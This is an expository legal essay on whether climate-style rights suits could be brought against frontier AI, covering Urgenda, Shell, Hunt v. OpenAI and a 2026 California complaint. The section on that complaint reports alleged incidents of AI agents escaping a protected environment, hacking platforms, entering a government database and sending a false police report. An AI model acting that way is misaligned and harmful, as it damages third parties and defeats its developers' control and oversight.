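# Obstacles to rights-based litigation against frontier AI development

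## How climate rights cases are built and what an AI case would copy

A rights-based suit claims that someone's actions or failure to act breached constitutional or human rights, such as the right to life. Since 2015, claimants have persuaded some courts that governments breach these rights by doing too little about climate change. Some lawyers and researchers now want similar suits over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of mostly private companies build these models. The proposed suits concern catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm ranging from mass death to human extinction.

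### Whom rights bind and who may sue

Human rights law traditionally binds states. The European Convention on Human Rights, on which many climate claimants rely, is a treaty among governments, and its first article requires each of them to secure the listed rights for everyone within its jurisdiction. Companies are not parties to it. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights are not binding, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, says it is contested whether companies have obligations like those of states. Lawyers use the term "horizontal effect" for cases where courts apply rights between private parties, either directly or through ordinary private law.

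Lawyers divide a state's human rights obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. A state fails to respect rights when it tortures prisoners, and fails to protect them when it lets a privately run factory poison its neighbours. Fulfilling rights means providing what people need to enjoy them, such as schools. The duty to protect, also called a positive obligation, covers dangers the state did not create. Someone suing over AI would rely heavily on this duty because it allows a suit against the government for leaving a company unchecked, whether or not the company itself owes anyone human rights duties.

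A claimant also needs standing, which means the court must accept that the danger affects them closely enough. This is hard to show when a threat affects everyone, because many courts look for an injury that sets the claimant apart from the general public.

### *Urgenda v. Netherlands*

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation that promotes a more sustainable society. According to *Climate Litigation*, a note on the case by the law firm Linklaters, Urgenda wrote to the Dutch government in November 2012 demanding that the country's greenhouse gas emissions fall at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020, and sued a year later. By its own count, it had 886 co-plaintiffs. Rodríguez-Garavito (2025) recalls in *Climate Change on Trial* that many observers thought the claim too radical for any court. Urgenda won in the District Court of The Hague in June 2015, in the Court of Appeal in October 2018, and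 in the Supreme Court on 20 December 2019.

The legal basis of the case changed on appeal. The District Court applied Dutch tort law and found that the State had breached its duty of care. In its view, Urgenda could not invoke the Convention directly because a foundation is not itself a victim. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Residents of the Netherlands can rely in Dutch courts on Article 2 of the Convention, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life. The Dutch Civil Code lets an interest group sue on behalf of people with similar interests, so Urgenda could rely on both articles for the residents. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld this, although it accepted that Urgenda could not have complained in its own name to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. By then the claim concerned only people now living in the Netherlands, so the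 judges did not need to decide whether unborn generations have rights.

The Supreme Court based the content of the duty on Strasbourg rulings about more ordinary disasters, including a gas explosion at a Turkish landfill that the authorities had known was dangerous for years. Under these rulings, a state must act once it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people. The court read "immediate" as directly threatening the people concerned, so the duty can cover harm that is decades away, and it cited a Strasbourg case on pollution that might appear only in twenty to fifty years. The duty also covers hazardous industry in private hands. It applies even when the harm is uncertain, in line with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm.

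The State still had some protection, because it owes reasonable measures rather than a guaranteed result, and a court may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. Human rights courts usually also leave states a margin of appreciation, or room to choose how they meet their duties. The Supreme Court held that the State could choose its measures but could not choose whether to act.

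Urgenda had little trouble establishing the facts, because the State accepted that a genuine threat of dangerous climate change existed and that emissions had to fall quickly. The planet had already warmed by about 1.1°C, and some of the consequences had arrived. Both sides relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member countries that assesses climate research, so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts on whether the danger was real.

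The State argued that its emissions were a tiny fraction of the world's and that cutting them would change little. The court answered that each country must do "its part". It relied on the UN climate convention, the international rule that states must not harm one another, and the general legal principle that whoever causes part of a harm is responsible for that part. The court also reasoned that because warming rises in step with total emissions, the world has a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that can still be emitted while keeping warming below a stated level with a stated probability. Every tonne avoided leaves more of that budget, so the court concluded that "no reduction is negligible".

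The hardest step was justifying the figure of 25%. It came from a 2007 IPCC scenario in which developed countries would cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to keep warming to about 2°C. The range was not binding, but governments had endorsed it at successive climate conferences, and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights allows judges to use such common ground to decide what a vague duty requires. The State's own record also weakened its case. It had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, and a minister had written in 2009 that the world needed 25–40% to stay on a credible path. The State then dropped to 20% as part of an EU-wide target and never explained to the judges' satisfaction why that was still responsible. When asked to extend its planned path of cuts for later decades back to 2020, it arrived at 28%.

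The State's last objection was that the order was political: it amounted to an instruction to legislate, and judges should not weigh climate policy. The Supreme Court agreed that Dutch courts may not dictate the content of a law, but said they may order the State to reach a goal and leave it to choose the means. Government and parliament have wide discretion over emissions, and courts decide only whether the two have stayed within the law. That law includes the Convention, because the Dutch Constitution requires judges to apply it. IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules* contrasts this ruling with decisions by several American courts to dismiss climate cases as political questions.

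The Dutch judges also limited their own reasoning. They held that a court may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, and they chose the bottom of the range. The State also had only a narrow gap left to close. At the time of the 2018 appeal ruling, forecasters expected a cut of 23%, plus or minus four points, partly because of a new way of calculating emissions. A government defending an AI case would probably quote these passages first.

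### The spread of climate rights cases

Rodríguez-Garavito's database holds 467 rights-based climate cases filed between January 2005 and December 2024, in 50 national courts and 13 regional and international bodies. Claimants filed 93% of them from 2015 onwards. The database includes any case whose petition or ruling uses both "climate change" and "rights", so some of its cases rely little on rights. In *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) count suits closer to *Urgenda* that challenge a government's economy-wide climate targets or policies. They found at least 163 between 2015 and 2025, including 15 in 2025.

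These cases are a small part of all climate litigation. Judicature's *The Global Rise of Climate Litigation* reports a cumulative total of 884 climate cases of all kinds in 2017, 1,550 in 2020 and 3,099 by mid-2025. Setzer and Higham, who also draw on other databases, put the total above 3,600 by the end of 2025, including 2,078 in the United States.

Claimants have brought suits like Urgenda's in Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Poland, South Korea and elsewhere, with mixed results. Major wins include the German Constitutional Court's 2021 ruling in *Neubauer* and the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 ruling against Switzerland in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Setzer and Higham identify 215 cases against governments since 2015 that reached a country's highest court, and judge more than half of the outcomes positive for climate action. Suits to make companies stop high-emitting activities or pay for global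 warming have made less progress. Courts have begun to hear them in full, but none has yet led to damages or an order to change behaviour. This record is a reason for claimants in an AI case to consider suing the state first.

### Early proposals to extend the model

When lawyers for Inuit communities prepared the first climate petition of this kind in 2003, they asked large human rights organisations for help and got little. Those groups thought of rights as belonging to people in prison or under torture. One of the lawyers told Rodríguez-Garavito that the groups accused the project of "diluting" the idea of rights.

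An early attempt to apply the model to other dangers met the same complaint. *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022), a question posted to an online forum in December 2022, asked whether the climate reasoning could apply to weapons of mass destruction or to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. One commenter worried that if everything becomes a human rights issue, the important ones get lost. Ramiro partly agreed, but asked why failing to stop nuclear proliferation should count for less than failing to deter torture. The scale of harm could not be the reason, and nobody on the thread settled whether probability was. That is a better question than the one about dilution, which many courts have in effect answered by accepting climate claims.

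A second commenter, who opposed the idea, brought AI into the discussion with a mock news report from 2029 in which a British judge delays a chip factory because planners had ignored the risk of human-level AI. The commenter predicted that people would abuse any right "not to die by AGI" to block development. Ramiro conceded the risk of abuse but doubted that courts were so daring, arguing that a judge might stop gain-of-function research or killer robots, particularly after they had done some harm, but was unlikely to rule against technology in general. Ramiro also noted that a company facing strict rules in one country can move to another, which is a particular problem for AI. Ramiro answered the argument that regulation works better than lawsuits by saying that regulation often arrives only after courts have recognised a right.

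Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, a 2024 study based partly on 53 interviews, reports that advocates working on existential risk had consulted lawyers pursuing suits that would treat imposing such risk as a tort, a human rights violation or a crime. Bliss withheld the details to protect confidentiality. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden have since argued that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction.

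### The claim against frontier AI

The strongest version of the claim would start from *Urgenda*, under which a state must act once there is a sufficiently genuine possibility of grave harm to its residents, even if the harm is uncertain and the activity is private. Leading experts say that frontier AI carries such a possibility. In 2023 the three most-cited AI researchers signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In a survey published around the start of 2024, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Governments know about the risk, and the British government acknowledged an existential risk from AI in May 2023. Claimants would argue that no regulator would let a chemical plant open if it had a one-in-twenty chance of killing the surrounding town. They would conclude that a state has failed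 to take suitable measures if it could require developers to prove their systems safe but leaves the decision to them.

| Part of the model | In *Urgenda* | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protected right | Life; private and family life | The same rights |
| State duty | Duty to protect, backed by climate treaties | Duty to protect, with no comparable treaty |
| Accepted evidence of harm | IPCC findings, which the State conceded | Expert warnings, which a state could dispute |
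| Number to measure conduct against | 25–40% by 2020 | None that governments have endorsed |
| State's own share of the cause | Emissions from Dutch territory | Large for states that host developers, unclear for others |
| Order the state can carry out | Cut emissions by at least 25% | Possible for specific safeguards, hard for an overall level of risk |

The AI claimant may be better placed than Urgenda was in one respect. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a government with one of them in its territory controls a substantial part of the cause. If the danger falls within a few decades, people alive today can also sue for themselves, and the case need not rely on future generations, who are prominent in the thinking of Bliss's advocates but whose standing is doubtful.

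The evidence for an AI case is weaker than for a climate case. Bliss cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, and contrasts this with William MacAskill's view that the total risk from all sources is likely below 1%. Researchers in the field warn that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. There is also no historical record of such catastrophes to check the estimates against, whereas the Dutch judges had a century and a half of measured warming.

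An AI case has no equivalent of the 25% figure in *Urgenda*, which the judges used both to decide that the State had done too little and to set what it had to do. The carbon budget behind that figure also let them reject the argument that other countries would keep emitting anyway, since each tonne avoided helps regardless of what other countries do. AI has no such steady relation between one developer's restraint and global risk. Stopping one company might lower the risk, leave it unchanged, or hand the lead to a more careless rival. The Dutch State made a similar argument about industry moving abroad and lost because it brought no proof, but a state with a leading AI developer might well be able to bring some.

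## Suits already brought against AI developers

Several claimants have already sued developers in American courts to restrain frontier AI because of its danger to society, relying mainly on state laws about defective products, public nuisance and unfair business practices. A federal court dismissed one of these suits in 2025 without weighing the evidence of danger, and a much larger one began in California in November 2026. Neither is a rights-based suit like *Urgenda*, but the first included a claim under a state constitution, and a claimant relying on the right to life would face many of the same objections.

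### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety and apply the precautionary principle to AI, but the bills failed early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wanted a pause in Hawaii until OpenAI adopted safety measures it had itself called for. One was to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, a promise it has since abandoned.

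Hunt made five claims, all under Hawaii law. Three concerned ChatGPT as a product and alleged that its design was defective, that OpenAI had designed it negligently, and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its risks. The fourth was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The fifth relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect its natural resources.

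OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that the court could not weigh society-wide interests against each other. It also argued that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. Hunt replied that he did not want to leave the matter to politicians who had done nothing about it.

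On 17 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for OpenAI in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.*, holding that Hunt lacked standing. It did not decide whether ChatGPT was dangerous or whether AI was a political question. To have standing in federal court, a claimant must have a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent, the defendant's conduct must be the cause, and the order sought must be likely to help, a requirement called redressability.

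Hunt failed to show injury partly because the harms he alleged lay in the future, and the court required such harms to be "certainly impending". The judge cited the complaint's tentative wording: professional jobs "could face" disruption, AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, and AI had "the potential to" worsen inequality. The court called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". It also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

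The judge's list did not include extinction. Hunt had described experts' warnings about extreme risks at length, but the harms he tied to Hawaii were mostly economic, cultural and political. The court therefore did not directly decide whether a well-supported risk of mass death could count as an injury. Its test would still be hard to pass, because the median expert put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5%, and an event with that probability is not "certainly impending". The Dutch courts required only a real and immediate risk, and they accepted one that was decades away.

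The second reason was that AI would affect Hunt no differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He answered that he had specialised knowledge of AI safety and a record of advocacy, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he said treated this as enough. The federal court replied that its rules were stricter and that expertise does not give someone a personal stake. Hunt had chosen to sue in federal court, although all his claims arose under state law. A Hawaii state court might have been more receptive on this point.

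To support its view, the court quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a May 2024 ruling by a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in that case complained about AI's risks to humanity, among other things. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society but reminded the plaintiffs that a courtroom is "not a town hall meeting". The judge dismissed the complaint, which included policy grievances unsuited to federal courts.

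Hunt also failed on redressability. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered similar systems in Hawaii and would keep doing so. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and that a court can act against a major contributor to a problem even when others remain. He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case in which the US Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal environmental agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how far regulation would reduce warming.

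The Hawaii court distinguished that case because Congress had authorised challenges to the agency. A claimant with such a procedural right need not meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy, but no statute gave Hunt one. The court observed that OpenAI did not appear to deny that AI carries certain risks, but Hunt had not explained how removing one company's products from Hawaii would reduce those risks.

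This was a weakness in the order Hunt requested as well as in American law. A Hawaiian business that lost access to ChatGPT could switch to a competitor the same day, so the local harms would probably continue. The order would do even less about catastrophic risk, because OpenAI could go on training more powerful models on the mainland. Hunt had no equivalent of the carbon budget, which the court in *Urgenda* used to answer a similar objection. The distinction from *Massachusetts* also suggests that a legislature could put later claimants in a stronger position than Hunt by giving residents a statutory right to challenge an agency's failure to regulate frontier AI.

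Of the five claims, the public trust claim was the closest to a rights-based suit. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports Hunt's July 2025 argument that the 2024 *Nāwahine* settlement had helped establish "the exact legal framework needed to address OpenAI's conduct". That settlement ended a climate case that young people had brought against Hawaii's transport department. Hunt's claim failed because OpenAI, unlike the department, is a private company. The public trust doctrine comes from Article XI of the Hawaii Constitution, which requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to protect natural resources, so the court held that a private company cannot breach it. Hunt argued that government bodies use OpenAI's products, but he had not sued any of them.

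The judge dismissed this claim permanently because OpenAI is not a public body, and rewriting the claim could not change that. The ruling leaves open whether Hunt could have used the doctrine against the State. He would have had to connect AI to the land, water, air, minerals and energy that the constitution mentions, which would be difficult for most of the harms he described.

The court gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to rewrite the other four claims and warned him that another failure on standing might be final. He filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction, an order to stop the conduct. On 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). A week later, OpenAI repeated its two successful arguments, that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against OpenAI alone would not cure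 them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The outcome of his second attempt is unclear.

### The California complaint of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, named as seven legal entities. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

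In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with events that the plaintiffs say have already happened. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. The complaint also alleges that developers' agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote count data in Georgia.

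In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) calls the July incident the complaint's most important example. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, has published its own findings. OpenAI will therefore find it hard to deny the basic facts of at least one event in the complaint.

The complaint then cites the developers' own warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The most recent warning came two days before the suit, when Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

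Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hunt had quoted the same remark in his essay and conceded that Altman was probably joking.

The plaintiffs conclude from this evidence that the companies do not understand their systems, have no reliable way to control them and must stop. Hetzscholdt objects that incomplete understanding does not mean a lack of control. Nobody can predict the behaviour of aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, yet society manages their risks. The comparison also partly supports the plaintiffs, because regulators must approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them.

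EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) sets out the two orders that the plaintiffs want:

- The defendants may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than the most capable ones they had when the plaintiffs filed the complaint.
- The defendants may not use AI systems to conduct or direct, autonomously, research and development of more capable systems.

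Existing models could stay on the market. The first order would set a ceiling without anyone having to calculate a level of risk, since it uses each company's best system on a given date. But a new model might be better than its predecessor at writing software and worse at biology, and a judge would need some way to decide whether it was "more capable" and so broke the order. The second order has a similar difficulty, because researchers already use AI as a tool and the court would have to decide when the AI had begun to direct the work. Hunt had listed conditions that would end his pause. Public Citizen told supporters, in a message that sommer (2026) reposted, that this pause should last until enforceable safety standards are in place.

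Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the developers did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and that Meta declined to comment to Reuters. As of 13 November, none of them had filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled.

A Florida case gives a better idea of how a developer may react. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's safety on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). In September the state requested an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The California plaintiffs can cite the pause as evidence that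 stopping is feasible, though OpenAI can also cite it to argue that no order is needed. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October.

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the suit succeeds, developers that voluntarily slow down together could be liable for doing so. A court order to slow down would give them a defence that a private agreement does not.

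### Why the plaintiffs chose unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Despite the law's name, the claimant need not be a competitor. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, even one that private parties have no right to sue under. Private claimants cannot win damages, but a court can order a company to stop a practice or not to start one it has proposed, so the statute suits claimants who want to prevent harm.

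The complaint lists five practices that it calls unlawful. Bot Mutiny gives them as:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

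The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to an existing prohibition. California makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission, although developers would answer that they did not know what their agents were doing. No comparable law forbids building a system more intelligent than people, so the plaintiffs have to challenge that under broader ideas such as public nuisance or unfairness. One common test of unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so the developers could present evidence of what AI contributes to medicine and science.

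Public nuisance is a plausible fit for the claim. The plaintiffs say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and California's definition of a nuisance covers both. The breadth of the danger hurt Hunt on standing, but here it is part of what the plaintiffs have to prove, because a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury. The nonprofits may avoid that rule by bringing the nuisance claim through the Unfair Competition Law.

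This statute applies to businesses, so the plaintiffs also avoid the problem that ended Hunt's public trust claim. Federal standing rules do not apply in state court, so they need not show that a catastrophe is certainly impending. They have also sued five leading developers at once, which weakens the argument that a competitor will take over, although an order from the San Francisco court would not bind companies in China.

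However, since California voters narrowed the statute in 2004, private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. To meet this requirement, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Under that ruling, the spending must serve the group's existing mission and be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

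This is an advantage over federal court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot obtain standing by spending money to campaign against something, in a decision that the Hawaii court cited against Hunt on another point. But an organisation founded to work on AI safety may struggle to meet the California rule, because it has to show that AI diverted it from other work. EconoTimes reports that, according to the complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund moved resources from other work. If the court accepts this for one plaintiff, the case can probably proceed.

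The developers' better defence may be judicial abstention. California courts can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when it would require them to settle complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. The state's appeal courts have abstained in disputes over healthcare finance and nursing home staffing. A freeze on frontier AI would involve a judge in policy much more than those disputes did, because the judge would have to define capability, supervise secret training runs and decide when the freeze should end. The developers could also point to political activity elsewhere, including new interest in Congress and the safety commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the White House in September 2026.

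The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that abstention makes most sense when a regulator with suitable powers already exists, and that Congress has not created one for frontier AI. The White House commitments carry no penalty for a company that ignores them. Abstention is also discretionary, so a judge could refuse the freeze and still hear a claim for a narrower order. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* nevertheless reports that lawyers are sceptical of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is considerably harder to make.

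### What changed in the pleading

Other American cases show why the 2026 complaint puts past incidents first. In July 2026 a federal court in California decided *Thele v. Google*, in which users objected that Google had switched on its Gemini AI in their email by default and said it "could have" gathered sensitive information from their messages. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, because what it could do is not enough for federal standing. Hunt's complaint also relied on what AI could do, on a larger scale.

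Hunt could not have written the 2026 complaint in May 2025, because the incidents at its centre had not yet happened. But he could have avoided some of his other difficulties by suing in state court, naming several developers as defendants, and seeking an order aimed at the training of new models. As an individual, he would still have had trouble showing a personal loss. An established organisation has an advantage here, as Urgenda had under different rules in the Netherlands.

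The hacked company and false police report in the new complaint are real harms that would support an order to contain AI agents properly or to test them without internet access. They do not by themselves justify the ban the complaint seeks on every more capable model. To win that ban, the plaintiffs need the court to accept the forecast of catastrophe, the kind of uncertain future harm that defeated Hunt. Their choice of law and court may let them argue this later, when the judge considers what to order, instead of losing on it at the start.

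## Whether constitutional rights bind private companies

The California plaintiffs rely on a statute written to regulate businesses. A claimant who invokes the right to life against OpenAI or Google has to explain why that right binds a private company, because most constitutions set out rights against the state. In some countries, courts hold that constitutional rights bind only the state. In others, rights influence the private law that companies must obey, or bind companies directly. Courts in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, take the first view, which is the least helpful to claimants.

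### The American state action rule

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment restrains the federal government in the same way. In 1883 the Supreme Court held in the *Civil Rights Cases* that the Fourteenth Amendment does not reach private conduct. Lawyers call this the state action rule. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery is a rare exception that binds private people too. Defenders of the rule say it protects private choice, because without it a church or a newspaper would have to justify its decisions to a judge as a government does.

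In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed a few situations in which a private body counts as the state: when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the two act jointly. Running an election or governing a company-owned town meets the first test, but supplying electricity does not. Building frontier AI would not meet it either, because companies and universities have developed AI from the beginning.

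Some state constitutions reach further than the federal Constitution. California's Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that the state's right to privacy binds private organisations, partly because its supporters had told voters in 1972 that it would restrain businesses. The same clause mentions life and safety, but a claimant would need similar evidence that those words apply to companies. Hunt's public trust claim failed in Hawaii because the text he relied on named only the state and its subdivisions.

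### Rights that shape private law

German courts apply constitutional rights to private disputes through private law. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in *Lüth* (1958). Erich Lüth, an official in Hamburg, had called for a boycott of a film by a director who had made Nazi propaganda. The civil courts ordered him to stop, because the Civil Code forbids people to harm others deliberately in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that basic rights express values that judges must consider whenever they interpret private law, so the civil courts should have given weight to Lüth's freedom of speech.

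Under indirect horizontal effect, the claimant sues under private law, and the judge uses the constitutional right to help interpret that law. This works best when the private law is vague, as with Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which makes a person liable for breaching unwritten standards of proper social conduct.

### *Milieudefensie v. Shell*

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and six other organisations used that article to sue Shell. In May 2021, the Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered Shell's own operations and the fuel its customers burn. The judges used the rights to life and to private and family life to interpret the standard of care, and took the 45% from scientific work on limiting warming to 1.5°C.

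In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) cancelled the order but accepted that Shell owed a duty. The court considered how serious the danger was, how much Shell had contributed to it and how much Shell could reduce it. Shell had been a major fossil fuel supplier for over a century, so the court expected more of it than of most companies. Shell argued that only legislators could weigh climate policy against affordable energy. The judges replied that neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had said that companies need only follow existing climate rules.

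The claimants lost because the court could not derive a percentage target from this duty. Shell had already set a slightly stricter target for its own operations than the claimants wanted and was well on the way to meeting it, so no breach was threatened. Shell had weakened earlier targets, but the judges did not think that this alone made a breach likely.

Customers' emissions, which the claimants put at about 95% of the total, were the larger problem. The 45% figure was an average for the whole world and every sector. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, Shell's total would rise while the world's might fall. The claimants then offered figures for oil and gas alone, but even when converted to the same base year, the experts' estimates ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The court refused to choose among them. It also held that the precautionary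 principle could not settle the matter, because that principle addresses uncertainty about whether conduct will cause harm, not about which standard to apply to Shell.

The judges also doubted that the order would reduce emissions. About two-thirds of the customer emissions Shell reported came from fuel that other companies had produced and Shell resold. Shell could comply by reselling less, and other traders could take over those sales. Its expert pointed out that the collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, had affected the oil market for only a few months in 2001. The court agreed with *Urgenda* that any real reduction helps, but the claimants had not shown that a limit on one company's sales would produce one.

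The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. The court will accept no new evidence and will review only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons (Insurance Journal, 2026). Shell has cross-appealed (Milieudefensie's oral argument, 2026, title page), so claimants elsewhere cannot yet treat the duty itself as settled. An advisory opinion is expected at the end of 2026 and a ruling in the first half of 2027, according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), though Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) says the ruling could come as late as the third quarter.

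Milieudefensie filed a second suit in April 2026, demanding that Shell stop drilling new oil and gas fields and cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050. The drilling demand does not depend on a percentage cut in emissions. In 2024 the appeal judges said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but the claimants had not asked for an order against those investments.

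### What would carry over to an AI developer

The court's reasons for finding a duty fit a frontier AI developer fairly well. The possible harm is at least as grave as that from climate change, and a developer can decide whether to train a more powerful model. The developer also has more direct control than Shell, because a model could escape during testing, before any customer is involved. Misuse by customers is more like Shell's customers burning its fuel, and the court rejected Shell's argument that it had no influence over that.

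The climate claimants had stronger legal support for the right they invoked than an AI claimant would have. The appeal court said there was "no doubt" that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and cited *Urgenda*, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, court rulings from Asia and the Americas, and UN resolutions. An AI claimant has no such body of law and would have to argue from the general right to life. Shell's contribution to existing warming was also established, whereas an AI developer could dispute that its work will ever cause a catastrophe.

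A claimant suing an AI developer might do better with a test that the Shell court chose not to use. It comes from a 1965 Dutch Supreme Court case about a man who fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery worker had left open in a café. Judges have since used that case to decide what precautions someone who creates a hazard must take, weighing the chance and severity of an accident against the burden of preventing it. The Shell court thought the test did not quite fit global climate change. A company running a dangerous experiment is much more like the worker who left the hatch open, and a court can use the test to require a specific precaution without setting a percentage. But a judge would still need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

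The argument about other suppliers would differ for an order not to train a model. A developer cannot comply with such an order by passing its sales to another trader, and the Shell court accepted that competitors find it harder to make up for a limit on production than for a limit on sales. But competitors might still build an equivalent model. Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in the order sought, so the judge would compare the danger with and without the order, much as the Hawaii court did when considering redressability.

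Existing regulation could also protect a developer. In March 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof (2026), Germany's highest civil court, rejected a claim against BMW by three directors of an environmental group. They wanted the company to stop selling petrol and diesel cars after October 2030 unless it could ensure that the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. The judges agreed that a company can obey every regulation and still breach its duty of care. But EU law already limited carmakers' emissions to protect the climate and set 2035 as the end date for new combustion-engine cars, and an earlier date imposed by a court would have undermined that decision. The judges also held that Germany's carbon budget does not bind individual companies, and that dividing the burden of cutting emissions is a task for the legislature.

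In Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026), Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff point out that the BMW claim was unusual. The claimants argued that the company's emissions would force the state to pass harsh climate laws later, which would restrict their freedom. They did not allege that the emissions would damage their health or property. An AI claimant would instead allege a direct danger to life, and the German Civil Code explicitly protects life.

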